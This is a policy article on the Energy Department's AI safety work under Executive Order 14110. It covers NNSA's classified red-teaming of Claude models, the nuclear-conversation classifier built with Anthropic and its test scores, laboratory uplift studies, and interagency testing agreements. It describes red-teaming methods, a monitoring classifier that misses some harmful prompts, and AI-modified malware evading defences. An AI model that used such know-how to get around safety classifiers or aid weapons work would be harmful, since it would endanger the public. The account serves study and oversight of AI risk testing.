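# Jennifer Granholm and the Energy Department's AI safety work under Executive Order 14110

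## What the executive order asked of Granholm's department

Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, served as US Secretary of Energy from 2021 to January 2025. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to federal agencies on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence. It made Granholm's Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for building tools to judge whether an AI model could help someone cause nuclear, chemical or biological harm. It also gave DOE other AI work on the electric grid, permits for energy projects and training scientists.

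An executive order directs the president's agencies. It cannot appropriate money, which only Congress can do, and a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

### Why an energy department

DOE owns 17 national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear stockpile and works to keep others from getting nuclear weapons. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the weapons laboratories came to rely on simulations, which need enormous computers, to check that ageing warheads would still work. *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), a DOE post from the day after the order was signed, said that the next of these computers, El Capitan, would mainly do stockpile work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

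Helena Fu, who coordinated DOE's AI work, described the rest of the department's resources to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2024): the world's two fastest supercomputers, with a third being installed, a leading position in producing both classified and unclassified scientific data, and over 40,000 people at the laboratories. Her testimony was also a pitch for a new AI programme, so its claims warrant some caution.

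For safety testing, the classified knowledge probably matters most. If a chatbot answers a question about the design of a nuclear device, someone has to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it would help a person trying to build one. Most of the people who can judge this hold security clearances and work for DOE or its contractors, so an AI company can't hire them as easily as it can hire biologists to check its model's answers about biology.

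This argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where much of the expertise sits in universities, companies and other agencies. Granholm's deputy, David Turk, partly addressed this at a Senate hearing in September 2023, some weeks before the order, when he said the laboratories already worked for other agencies, including on biodefence, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach*. At the same hearing, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory made a different argument, that there were far too many large language models to check by hand. He counted more than 1,000 in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China, and proposed using supercomputers and other AI systems to check them.

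### The vocabulary of the order

Turk told the senators that DOE could develop methods for "red-teaming" AI models. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, experts act as adversaries and try to make the model produce harmful or faulty behaviour. This work happens in a testbed, which is a facility or computing environment equipped for rigorous tests that others can repeat.

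CBRN weapons or threats are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The order defines a similar but narrower legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), works across many kinds of task, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. One example in the definition is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model counts even if its maker has added safeguards against such use, which is sensible because people find ways around safeguards.

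### Section 4.1(b)

Section 4.1(b) of the order contains the core of DOE's assignment (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary of Energy had to develop and carry out a plan for the department's AI model evaluation tools and testbeds within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy security threats or hazards. The list therefore covers DOE's civilian responsibilities, such as the grid, as well as weapons.

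Biden also required tools and testbeds capable of assessing "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". DOE therefore had to prepare for models that did not yet exist. Developers were releasing stronger models every few months, so a test built around those of late 2023 would soon have been of little use. The order does not define "near-term" or specify how to extrapolate capabilities, which is arguably the hardest technical problem in that paragraph of the order.

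The order also directed the department to reduce the danger by developing "model guardrails", measures that stop or limit harmful output. But DOE did not own the commercial models, and Section 4.1(b) did not require companies to submit models for testing or install guardrails designed by DOE. It directed the Secretary only to consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and outside evaluators "as appropriate".

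The order also required DOE to implement its plan only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". That qualifier is common in executive orders, but it matters a lot here because the order brought no new money and the paragraph twice directed the Secretary to use existing solutions. Read strictly, the order firmly required only a plan by day 270, and how much of it DOE then built depended on its budget.

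The other limit is that DOE was to do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". DOE designs nuclear weapons, so it could in principle use its tests of how well AI models help with weapons design to design weapons itself. The clause rules that out for this programme. It also matters for safety, because a good set of questions for measuring weapons knowledge, with the correct answers attached, is itself dangerous to keep.

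Section 4.1(b) contains no duty to publish or report anything. Other parts of the order required Homeland Security to send the President a report on CBRN risks and DOE to issue a public report on the grid. This difference in drafting is much of the reason outsiders could check some of DOE's AI work but not the rest.

### Where DOE only advised

Several sections name the Secretary of Energy without putting her in charge. Section 4.1(a) directed the Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write guidelines for AI developers, including on red-teaming, in coordination with DOE and others. It also gave Commerce a role in making testbeds available, again with DOE, so both departments were involved in testing environments from the start.

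Section 4.2 required companies to tell Commerce about their most powerful models and computing clusters. Commerce would decide which models and clusters had to be reported, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, the threshold for models was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or a thousandth of that (10²³) for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

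In section 4.4 of the order, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to lead a study, within 180 days, of whether people could misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The Secretary was to consult the Secretary of Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. DOE's post of 31 October 2023 mistakenly describes DOE and the science office as doing the evaluation in consultation with Homeland Security. DOE's experts contributed, but under the order Homeland Security was responsible for the study and its recommendations to the President. DOE had a similar advisory role in a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

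Section 4.7 dealt with the government's own data. A council of federal data officers was to consult DOE, among others, and write guidelines within 270 days for identifying datasets whose release could help someone build CBRN weapons. Every agency would then have another 180 days to review its own data. This review could have been the bigger job for DOE, which holds a large amount of scientific data. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI calculated that the latest possible deadline for the review was 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

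### What the department delivered

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) states that agencies completed every action due in the first year on schedule, more than one hundred in all. This is the administration's assessment of its own work, and two outside checks cover parts of it. Stanford HAI and its partners kept a public tracker that compared each White House claim with any independent evidence they could find, though they last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the risk assessments for critical infrastructure.

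| DOE task | Deadline | Outcome | Evidence beyond the White House's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of AI risks to energy infrastructure, 4.3(a)(i) | 28 January 2024, then yearly | Interim assessment; public summary on 29 April 2024 | GAO confirmed submission and found gaps |
| Pilot to help train 500 researchers, 5.2(b) | 27 February 2024 | Web portal listing training programmes | The portal, with no count of people trained |
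| Public report on AI and the grid, 5.2(g)(i) | 27 April 2024 | Report on 29 April 2024 | The report itself |
| AI tools for science and permitting, 5.2(g)(ii) | 27 April 2024 | $13 million initiative; tools still in development | DOE announcements |
| Coordinating office, 5.2(g)(v) | 27 April 2024 | Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, December 2023 | DOE announcement; Senate testimony by its director |
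| Plan for evaluation tools and testbeds, and guardrails, 4.1(b) | 26 July 2024 | White House reported tools and testbeds in use | None in the Stanford HAI tracker |

DOE set up the coordinating office first, announcing the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies on 12 December 2023, more than four months early. Fu became its director, and by April 2024 she was also the department's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. Her brief also covered biotechnology, quantum computing and microelectronics. The office had to produce a common strategy for a department whose laboratories and programmes have their own budgets and habits, and it worked, as Fu put it, "with and through other DOE offices". The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) still listed it among the department's offices active in AI in September 2025.

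DOE released most of its visible output on 29 April 2024, a Monday. The 180-day deadline had fallen on the Saturday before, but the White House counted the work as on schedule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days* (2024). The main document was the grid report, the Department of Energy's *AI for Energy* (2024), on how AI could help plan, permit, finance and run the electricity system. The laboratories issued a companion volume on longer-term research. Both are about what AI can do for energy, as section 5.2(g) required, and have little to do with AI safety in the sense of section 4. Granholm's statement that day, in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), likewise dealt with climate, cancer and AI's growing demand for electricity.

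The permitting tools were at an earlier stage. DOE put $13 million into VoltAIc, an initiative to speed up siting and permitting decisions for clean energy projects. DOE and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also began building PolicyAI, a language-model testbed for software that would help officials with environmental reviews, for instance by sorting public comments. The order had set a 180-day deadline for the tools. In September, more than four months after that deadline, Fu still described a research team that "is investigating potential uses" of AI in the process. The White House had called the item complete in April. Stanford HAI also listed it as "implemented", but its researchers wrote "in progress" in the accompanying note, which seems more accurate.

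Another part of 5.2(g) told DOE to expand partnerships that used its computers and AI testbeds for science, energy and national security. For this requirement, Stanford HAI accepted the AI Testbed at Argonne, which DOE had opened to more researchers in January 2024. Scientists used that facility to try out new AI chips, not to check whether a chatbot knows how to enrich uranium. DOE's documents use "testbed" for both kinds of testing, so readers of a progress report have to work out which one it means.

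The training programme has the weakest evidence of these tasks. Section 5.2(b) gave DOE 120 days to establish a pilot with the National Science Foundation, "with the goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025". On 27 February 2024, the day of the deadline, DOE launched a web portal listing the two agencies' existing opportunities in AI education and work. Stanford HAI marked the task as implemented based on the portal (and wrongly gave the deadline as 150 days). The implemented status may be technically correct, since the order asked for a pilot to enhance existing programmes and treated the 500 as a goal. But neither the White House claim in the tracker nor Fu's testimony gives the number of people trained, so they don't show how close DOE came to that goal.

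### The risk assessment for energy infrastructure

Outside section 4.1(b), only section 4.3 required DOE to examine AI as a danger. It gave each federal agency responsible for a critical infrastructure sector 90 days to assess how AI might make that sector more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. DOE is responsible for energy, so its cybersecurity and emergency office wrote that sector's assessment, with help from Lawrence Livermore, and published a summary in April.

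The Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) describes the assessment as interim and promises an update by the end of that year. The assessors found ten broad uses of AI in the sector and four sources of risk: accidental AI failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile use of AI, and tampering with the AI software supply chain. One possible attack on an AI system is poisoning, in which someone alters the data a model learns from, such as records of how the energy system operates, so that it learns the wrong behaviour, Utility Dive reported. Attackers could also use AI to search documents for weak points before an attack, or pair it with drones. S&P Global quoted the department's view that AI is risky if "deployed naïvely" and that human supervision and protection of important data would help.

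The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) records only that agencies reported completing their 90-day tasks. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) confirmed that the agencies had submitted all 17 assessments, including energy's, and compared each with six basic steps of risk assessment. All 17 identified uses of AI, and nearly all proposed ways to reduce the risks. But only one estimated how likely any risk was, and none fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both an event's likelihood and the harm it would do. Ten did not try to match remedies to risks.

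GAO withheld which findings applied to which sector, so most of them cannot be attributed to DOE specifically. The exception is the finding about the level of risk, which applies to every assessment. DOE's document described what might go wrong with AI for a grid operator but did not fully work out which dangers deserved attention first. This gap is excusable in a first attempt. Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on such a new technology, and GAO put part of the fault on Homeland Security, whose template had also left out likelihood.

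### Completion of the core task

No comparable audit is available to check the official account of section 4.1(b). Stanford HAI stopped updating its tracker five weeks before the deadline, when the status of this task was still blank. On the day of the deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment on AI* (2024) said that agencies "reported" all their 270-day actions complete. It said DOE had developed and expanded its testbeds and evaluation tools and was using them to assess model safety and security, especially for risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. Three months later, the White House added in its one-year review that DOE had already used them to test models' risk to nuclear security.

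Neither passage mentions the guardrails the order also required, or any specific model, test or result. Both passages could describe either a substantial programme or a modest one.

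## How the laboratories tested models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks

The White House did not name the models that DOE had tested for nuclear risk, but one of the companies involved, Anthropic, announced in November 2024 that NNSA had been red-teaming its Claude models since April. This is the best-documented case of DOE testing a commercial model. NNSA did most of the red-teaming while Granholm was secretary. Anthropic turned the work into a safety tool only after she left, and all its published test scores come from that later period.

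### Red-teaming Claude in a classified environment

NNSA began with Claude 3 Sonnet, three months before the deadline for DOE's plan on evaluation tools. Its specialists tested whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot programme ran through February 2025, so they had time to also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model that Anthropic had introduced in June 2024. Anthropic took part voluntarily.

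The tests took place in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before. The setting matters because a weapons specialist can reveal classified information by asking a chatbot the right question, and would reveal more by correcting its answer. On a classified system, the testers could presumably use everything they knew.

Anthropic did not publicly disclose the results of NNSA's tests of Claude. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public therefore doesn't know how many questions NNSA asked, how often Claude gave an answer that was both correct and useful to a weapon builder, or whether the newer model was more dangerous than the older one. Anthropic and NNSA later built a safeguard, so they evidently thought some conversations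 were worth watching for. The safeguard is only weak evidence that the tested models were dangerous, because a company might build the same one as a precaution against its future models.

### From red-teaming to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, around spring 2025, NNSA and Anthropic started work on the safeguard. NNSA had to keep its weapons knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share this information with the other.

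NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about developing nuclear weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content as concerning or benign. Anthropic compared the classifier to an email spam filter.

To test the classifier without using real chats, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. The final set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

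This classifier is the closest thing on the public record to the "model guardrails" that Biden told DOE to develop. But Anthropic, a private company, built it months after Trump revoked the order. The classifier only labels conversations, and what happens to a flagged user depends on Anthropic's other safeguards. When Anthropic announced it in August 2025, the company was running it experimentally on part of Claude's traffic.

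### How much the test scores can support

In the tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and never flagged a benign prompt as harmful. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The other 5.2% of the harmful prompts passed as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported.

Anthropic's announcement does not include a breakdown of the prompts, but one can be estimated from the error rates. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, and its overall error rate was 3.8%. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, which makes *h* about 73%. Of just over 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

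Eighty benign prompts is a small sample for estimating how often false alarms occur. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false flags in 80 prompts is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. A perfect score therefore rules out only rates above about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Even this assumes that the artificial prompts resemble real conversations and are independent of each other, which is doubtful for prompts generated from a common stock of examples.

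A rate of 3.7% may sound low, but it would be a serious problem when almost every conversation is innocent. Take an invented case in which 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 20 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20. How useful its flags were would then depend almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

| True false-positive rate | False flags | Real attempts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
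|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | 19 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 19 | 66% |

Anthropic's test is consistent with every row of this table. To show that the false positive rate was below 0.1%, the company would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a mistake. The 96% accuracy figure doesn't establish the rate either, because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the invented case, a classifier that called everything benign would be 99.98% accurate but would catch no harmful prompts.

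The scores may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. Axios reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores partly reflect how well the classifier had learned those examples, and it would probably do worse on new ones.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on real users' conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about the news, because events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the headlines. Hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified them as harmless. This second step is sensible because rechecking a few thousand conversations takes much less work than rechecking all of them, and it makes a fairly high false-positive rate tolerable. Anthropic judged that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but it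 didn't report how many flags were false or how many real attempts at misuse there were.

Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in practice comes from its own staff. During routine testing, some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test of obvious cases, but someone who really wanted help with a weapon would have more reason to disguise the question.

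### Whether a chatbot adds much to nuclear risk

All of this work assumes that a lack of knowledge helps stop people from building nuclear weapons. Some experts think a lack of material matters much more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security specialists and a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation. Its summary of the workshops, *Research Update* (2026), identifies access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck. Someone with a perfect design from a chatbot would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which is protected by several independent layers of security. The Forum therefore suggested that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a more appropriate focus than the capabilities of AI models.

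This is a strong argument, but the Forum was studying the security of civilian sites and materials, and it deliberately left out weapons design because progress there would have required classified information. Its workshops therefore did not measure how much a model could help with a design. The participants also thought AI might make the material easier to reach by piecing together public information about a facility, planning an attack or deceiving staff. If they are right, some of the most dangerous conversations would be about a site's security and might never mention weapons. It is unclear whether a classifier built to spot weapons development would flag them.

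NNSA and Anthropic had argued for testing before the Forum published. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation under Granholm, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that represent nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic argued that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high. Both arguments hold that the harm would be so great that even a small contribution from AI is worth checking for.

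That view seems right as a reason to test, even if material is the main obstacle. The argument from material is most convincing for a small group with no access to any. It is weaker for a government that can produce its own material but has never built a weapon, and for radiological devices, which don't need weapons-grade material. NNSA's red-teaming is probably the best evidence anyone has gathered on how much design help from a chatbot would matter in those cases.

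NNSA has a good reason to keep those results secret, since the marked answers could help someone design a weapon. But the secrecy means that legislators can't tell whether the programme deserves more money, and outside researchers can't check whether the tests were any good. The Frontier Model Forum found that, without realistic information about threats, AI developers also struggle to design tests or decide what level of risk is too high. It wants to develop evaluations that need no classified information, and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* now aims to establish methods that companies can share.

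NNSA's list of indicators let a company act on the government's conclusions without learning the reasons for them, but it does not help the public. In principle, NNSA could publish how many questions it asked and what share of the answers its experts judged useful, compared with what a person could find through a search engine. Even that would carry some risk, because someone trying to build a weapon would learn which model to ask.

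### The Homeland Security report

NNSA led the government's nuclear and radiological tests of frontier models, according to the Department of Energy's undated web page *AI*. DOE had a smaller role in the work on chemical and biological threats, which the page says it coordinated with other agencies.

The main document from Granholm's time is the report on AI and CBRN threats that the executive order required from Homeland Security. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June, MeriTalk reported. DOE contributed, as did AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning that wide access to advanced AI could give hostile actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct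 CBRN attacks". Axios' *DHS* (2024) noted that, according to the report, some of the chemical and biological models then available had high failure rates and made things up, though their accuracy would probably improve.

They recommended that the government write standard sets of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". They also wanted the government to train red-teamers in CBRN threats, provided they passed background checks or held security clearances. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, it was unclear what the question sets would involve.

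Despite its title, the report concentrated on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that this was because AI was further along in chemistry and biology, and because DOE was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. She added that looking into AI more deeply had left her less worried, partly because physically making such weapons remains hard.

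### Los Alamos and the laboratory bench

Researchers can openly study how hard laboratory work is, because biology offers safe tasks that need many of the same skills as dangerous ones. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico announced such a study, which both linked to the executive order. They wanted to measure "uplift", or how much better people perform with an AI model than without it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) cited earlier experiments in which GPT-4 had given a mild uplift on written tasks related to biological threats. But writing down the steps of an experiment is much easier than carrying them out. OpenAI (2024) planned to have both experts and novices do laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, a model that could handle images and speech as well as text.

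The published study was smaller and appeared in December 2025, almost a year after Granholm left office. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each had to get *E. coli* to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, over three days. Anyone who failed could try again.

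On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the count was four with o1 and three without. A final chemical analysis detected the protein in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the other.

With ten people, these differences mean very little. If o1 had made no difference, the group using it would still have had about a one-in-four chance of leading by at least as much on the first attempt. The researchers acknowledged that the study was too small for statistical significance and called the results "consistent with" uplift. They had also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any real effect. Los Alamos National Laboratory's publicity article *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) was less careful, stating that the findings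 show ways in which AI can raise novices' skills.

The observations are more useful than the scores. The team had first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, which OpenAI had expected to speed up learning. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-only o1 seemed to fix these problems, though some participants complained that its long answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that equipment is a likely point of failure for novices, and that a model that refused to give specific instructions for operating it might hold back a malicious novice.

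They also argued that formal tests of statistical significance make little sense for studies like this, because people and circumstances vary too much. A larger trial outside DOE suggests this was too pessimistic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the series, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, so the models gave no measurable help. This is better evidence than the Los Alamos pilot, but going by the percentages, only about four people with AI and five without it finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on completion. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so neither is a good guide to the risk from the models of late 2026.

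### Testing many models at once

Bench studies will always lag behind the models because they take weeks or months to plan and run. Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed running one or a few large studies to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning the results into automated tests for later models. DOE's laboratories were already working on automation, but mostly for cybersecurity. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Shaun Gleason listed AI groups at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, and described their job as protecting AI systems from cyberattack (*Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason*, 2024). Livermore and Pacific Northwest do not appear to have published anything like the Los Alamos study. Pacific Northwest's later experiments with Anthropic concerned the defence of infrastructure.

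Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, went furthest in building tools to test large numbers of models. Its Center for AI Security Research developed Lantern, which lets researchers try out attacks on AI systems interactively, and Photon, which uses supercomputers to look for weaknesses in many models. The centre's director, Edmon Begoli, said that human assessments take months, while an agency may need to deploy a system within a month, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. He said this after Chris Wright had succeeded Granholm, when Photon was still some months from release.

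Oak Ridge was also more open about results than NNSA could be. Gleason told the senators that Oak Ridge researchers had used AI to modify existing malware, which got past the latest commercial AI-based defences about 80% of the time, and that they had told the vendors. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* presents Photon and Lantern as tools for finding how attackers could fool or exploit an AI system. That is a different task from checking large numbers of models for dangerous knowledge of weapons, which Rick Stevens had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

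## How the work was divided with the AI Safety Institute, and what survived

While DOE's laboratories were testing models, the Commerce Department was setting up its own testing body, the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute planned to examine the same companies' models for some of the same dangers. Executive Order 14110 had directed the two departments to coordinate on testing environments but had not specified which dangers each should test for. The departments settled that between themselves in the summer of 2024.

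### The 2024 memorandum of understanding

Much of the agreement concerns meetings, information and costs. The important part for safety is a pair of lists, in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce, of what each department "intends to" do. The lists divide the tests like this:

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
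| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads; DOE also performs them | DOE performs them; nobody leads |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

Autonomy here means a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself, and loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Commerce would also lead negotiations on behalf of both departments for access to companies' models. In return, DOE would make its "best effort" to give Commerce time on DOE supercomputers and cloud testbeds, including classified ones for staff with the right clearances.

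Suppose a company finished a model in September 2024 and planned to release it that winter. Commerce would ask the company for early access for itself and DOE. The AI Safety Institute would then test whether the model could break into computer networks, act for long periods without supervision, or explain how to make a nerve agent. DOE's specialists would ask it about nuclear and radiological weapons. They could ask some of these questions on an ordinary computer, but they would need the model in a classified environment to ask the classified ones, as in NNSA's tests of Claude. There they could also ask classified questions about chemical and biological weapons. Afterwards DOE would brief Commerce staff who had clearances and a need to know.

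The two departments' biological results could conflict. The institute might find that the model provided no information about growing a pathogen that people couldn't find online, while DOE's classified tests showed that it supplied one step that amateurs usually get wrong. The memorandum has no rule for whose result counts. Commerce leads only the unclassified tests, and DOE merely "performs" its own. Any institute staff without clearances couldn't learn why DOE disagreed. Both departments might also ask the model nearly the same unclassified questions.

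Some overlap is useful, though, because two teams with different knowledge will probably catch more than one would, and unclassified tests are easier to repeat and to discuss with the company. But the arrangement lacked someone to reconcile the results. That job would presumably have fallen to the two coordinators, Helena Fu for DOE and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director. They intended to communicate regularly about red-teaming and expected to meet at least once a year.

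The departments also reached no agreement on what to do if a model failed. The memorandum gave them no power to demand access or delay a release, and it did not legally bind either department. Each paid its own costs, if it had the funds. The memorandum runs for five years, but either side can leave on 30 days' notice. These terms presumably made it easier to sign, but they also left DOE's share of the work dependent on whoever ran the department next.

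Two of Granholm's under secretaries signed the memorandum, rather than Granholm herself. They were Geraldine Richmond, responsible for science and innovation, who signed on 22 July, and Jill Hruby, who headed NNSA. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, added the last signature on 22 August. The departments had intended to announce the agreement within 30 days, by 21 September, but did so on 30 October. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) says only that it was "signed earlier this year". The announcement came on the first anniversary of the executive order and six days after Biden issued a larger directive on AI and national security, so the departments may have delayed it to fit the occasion.

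### What the National Security Memorandum added

Biden signed that directive, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 24 October 2024. In it, he gave agencies instructions, whereas the two departments had recorded only intentions in their agreement. DOE would lead the whole government's assessment of nuclear risk, mainly through NNSA. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified pre-release testing for the other risks. Biden assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) classified cyber tests, which the departments' agreement had left out.

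NNSA's instructions were much more detailed than section 4.1(b) of the executive order:

- By 21 February 2025, it had to "seek to develop" the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. This meant automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to move a company's model into a secure facility.
- By 22 April, DOE had to use this system to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it.
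- By 21 July, and every year after that, DOE had to send the President its findings, any corrective action it recommended, and a judgement on whether its testing methods were good enough.

DOE had to test each model as it came and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning, which is extra training that could make the model better at the harmful task. The requirement is sensible because anyone who can download a model can also fine-tune it.

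The 30-day limit starts only when NNSA has the model "at an appropriate classification level", so it excludes the time spent negotiating with the company and installing the model on a secure system. A company could release its model before the 30 days began, and because the testing was voluntary, nobody could make it wait.

Biden still did not put any one agency in charge of classified chemical and biological tests, although Lawfare summarised the memorandum as giving responsibility for these threats to Homeland Security. DOE, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had until 22 May 2025 to write a joint roadmap for the tests. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret results, while DOE would set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run the tests. The roadmap also had to consider how to keep people from mistaking the tests for weapons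 development. The United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so a secret programme to measure how well AI helps make them could easily alarm other governments.

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main channel for warning a developer about a dangerous model. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. So the company in the invented example would probably hear from the institute even about a nuclear danger that NNSA had found.

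The Department of Energy's summary, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), is accurate on nuclear testing but overstates the department's role elsewhere. It lists leading the effort to streamline permits for AI infrastructure as one of DOE's tasks, but Biden had assigned that to the White House Chief of Staff's office, in coordination with DOE and others.

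All of these testing deadlines fell after Granholm left office. The one visible result during her time was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute launched on 20 November 2024 and chaired. DOE joined with ten of its 17 laboratories, including the three that design and maintain nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The other founding members were the Defense Department (including NSA), Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), the members would jointly develop new tests and conduct risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The taskforce could have reconciled conflicting results on biological risk, but the announcement contains no procedure for this.

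### After the revocation

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, DOE lost its duties under section 4.1(b). Its agreement with Commerce did not automatically end, because the two departments had signed it under their own statutory powers. It runs until 22 August 2029 unless they end it early. A department that wanted to leave would have to notify the other, but would not have to tell the public.

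The National Security Memorandum was also a separate document. The law firm Covington wrote after the election, in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that Trump might rescind, replace or keep it. DOE's annual reports under the memorandum would go to the President, so the lack of public reports doesn't show whether the department wrote any.

NNSA's nuclear testing clearly did outlast the order, since its work with Anthropic went on under the new administration.

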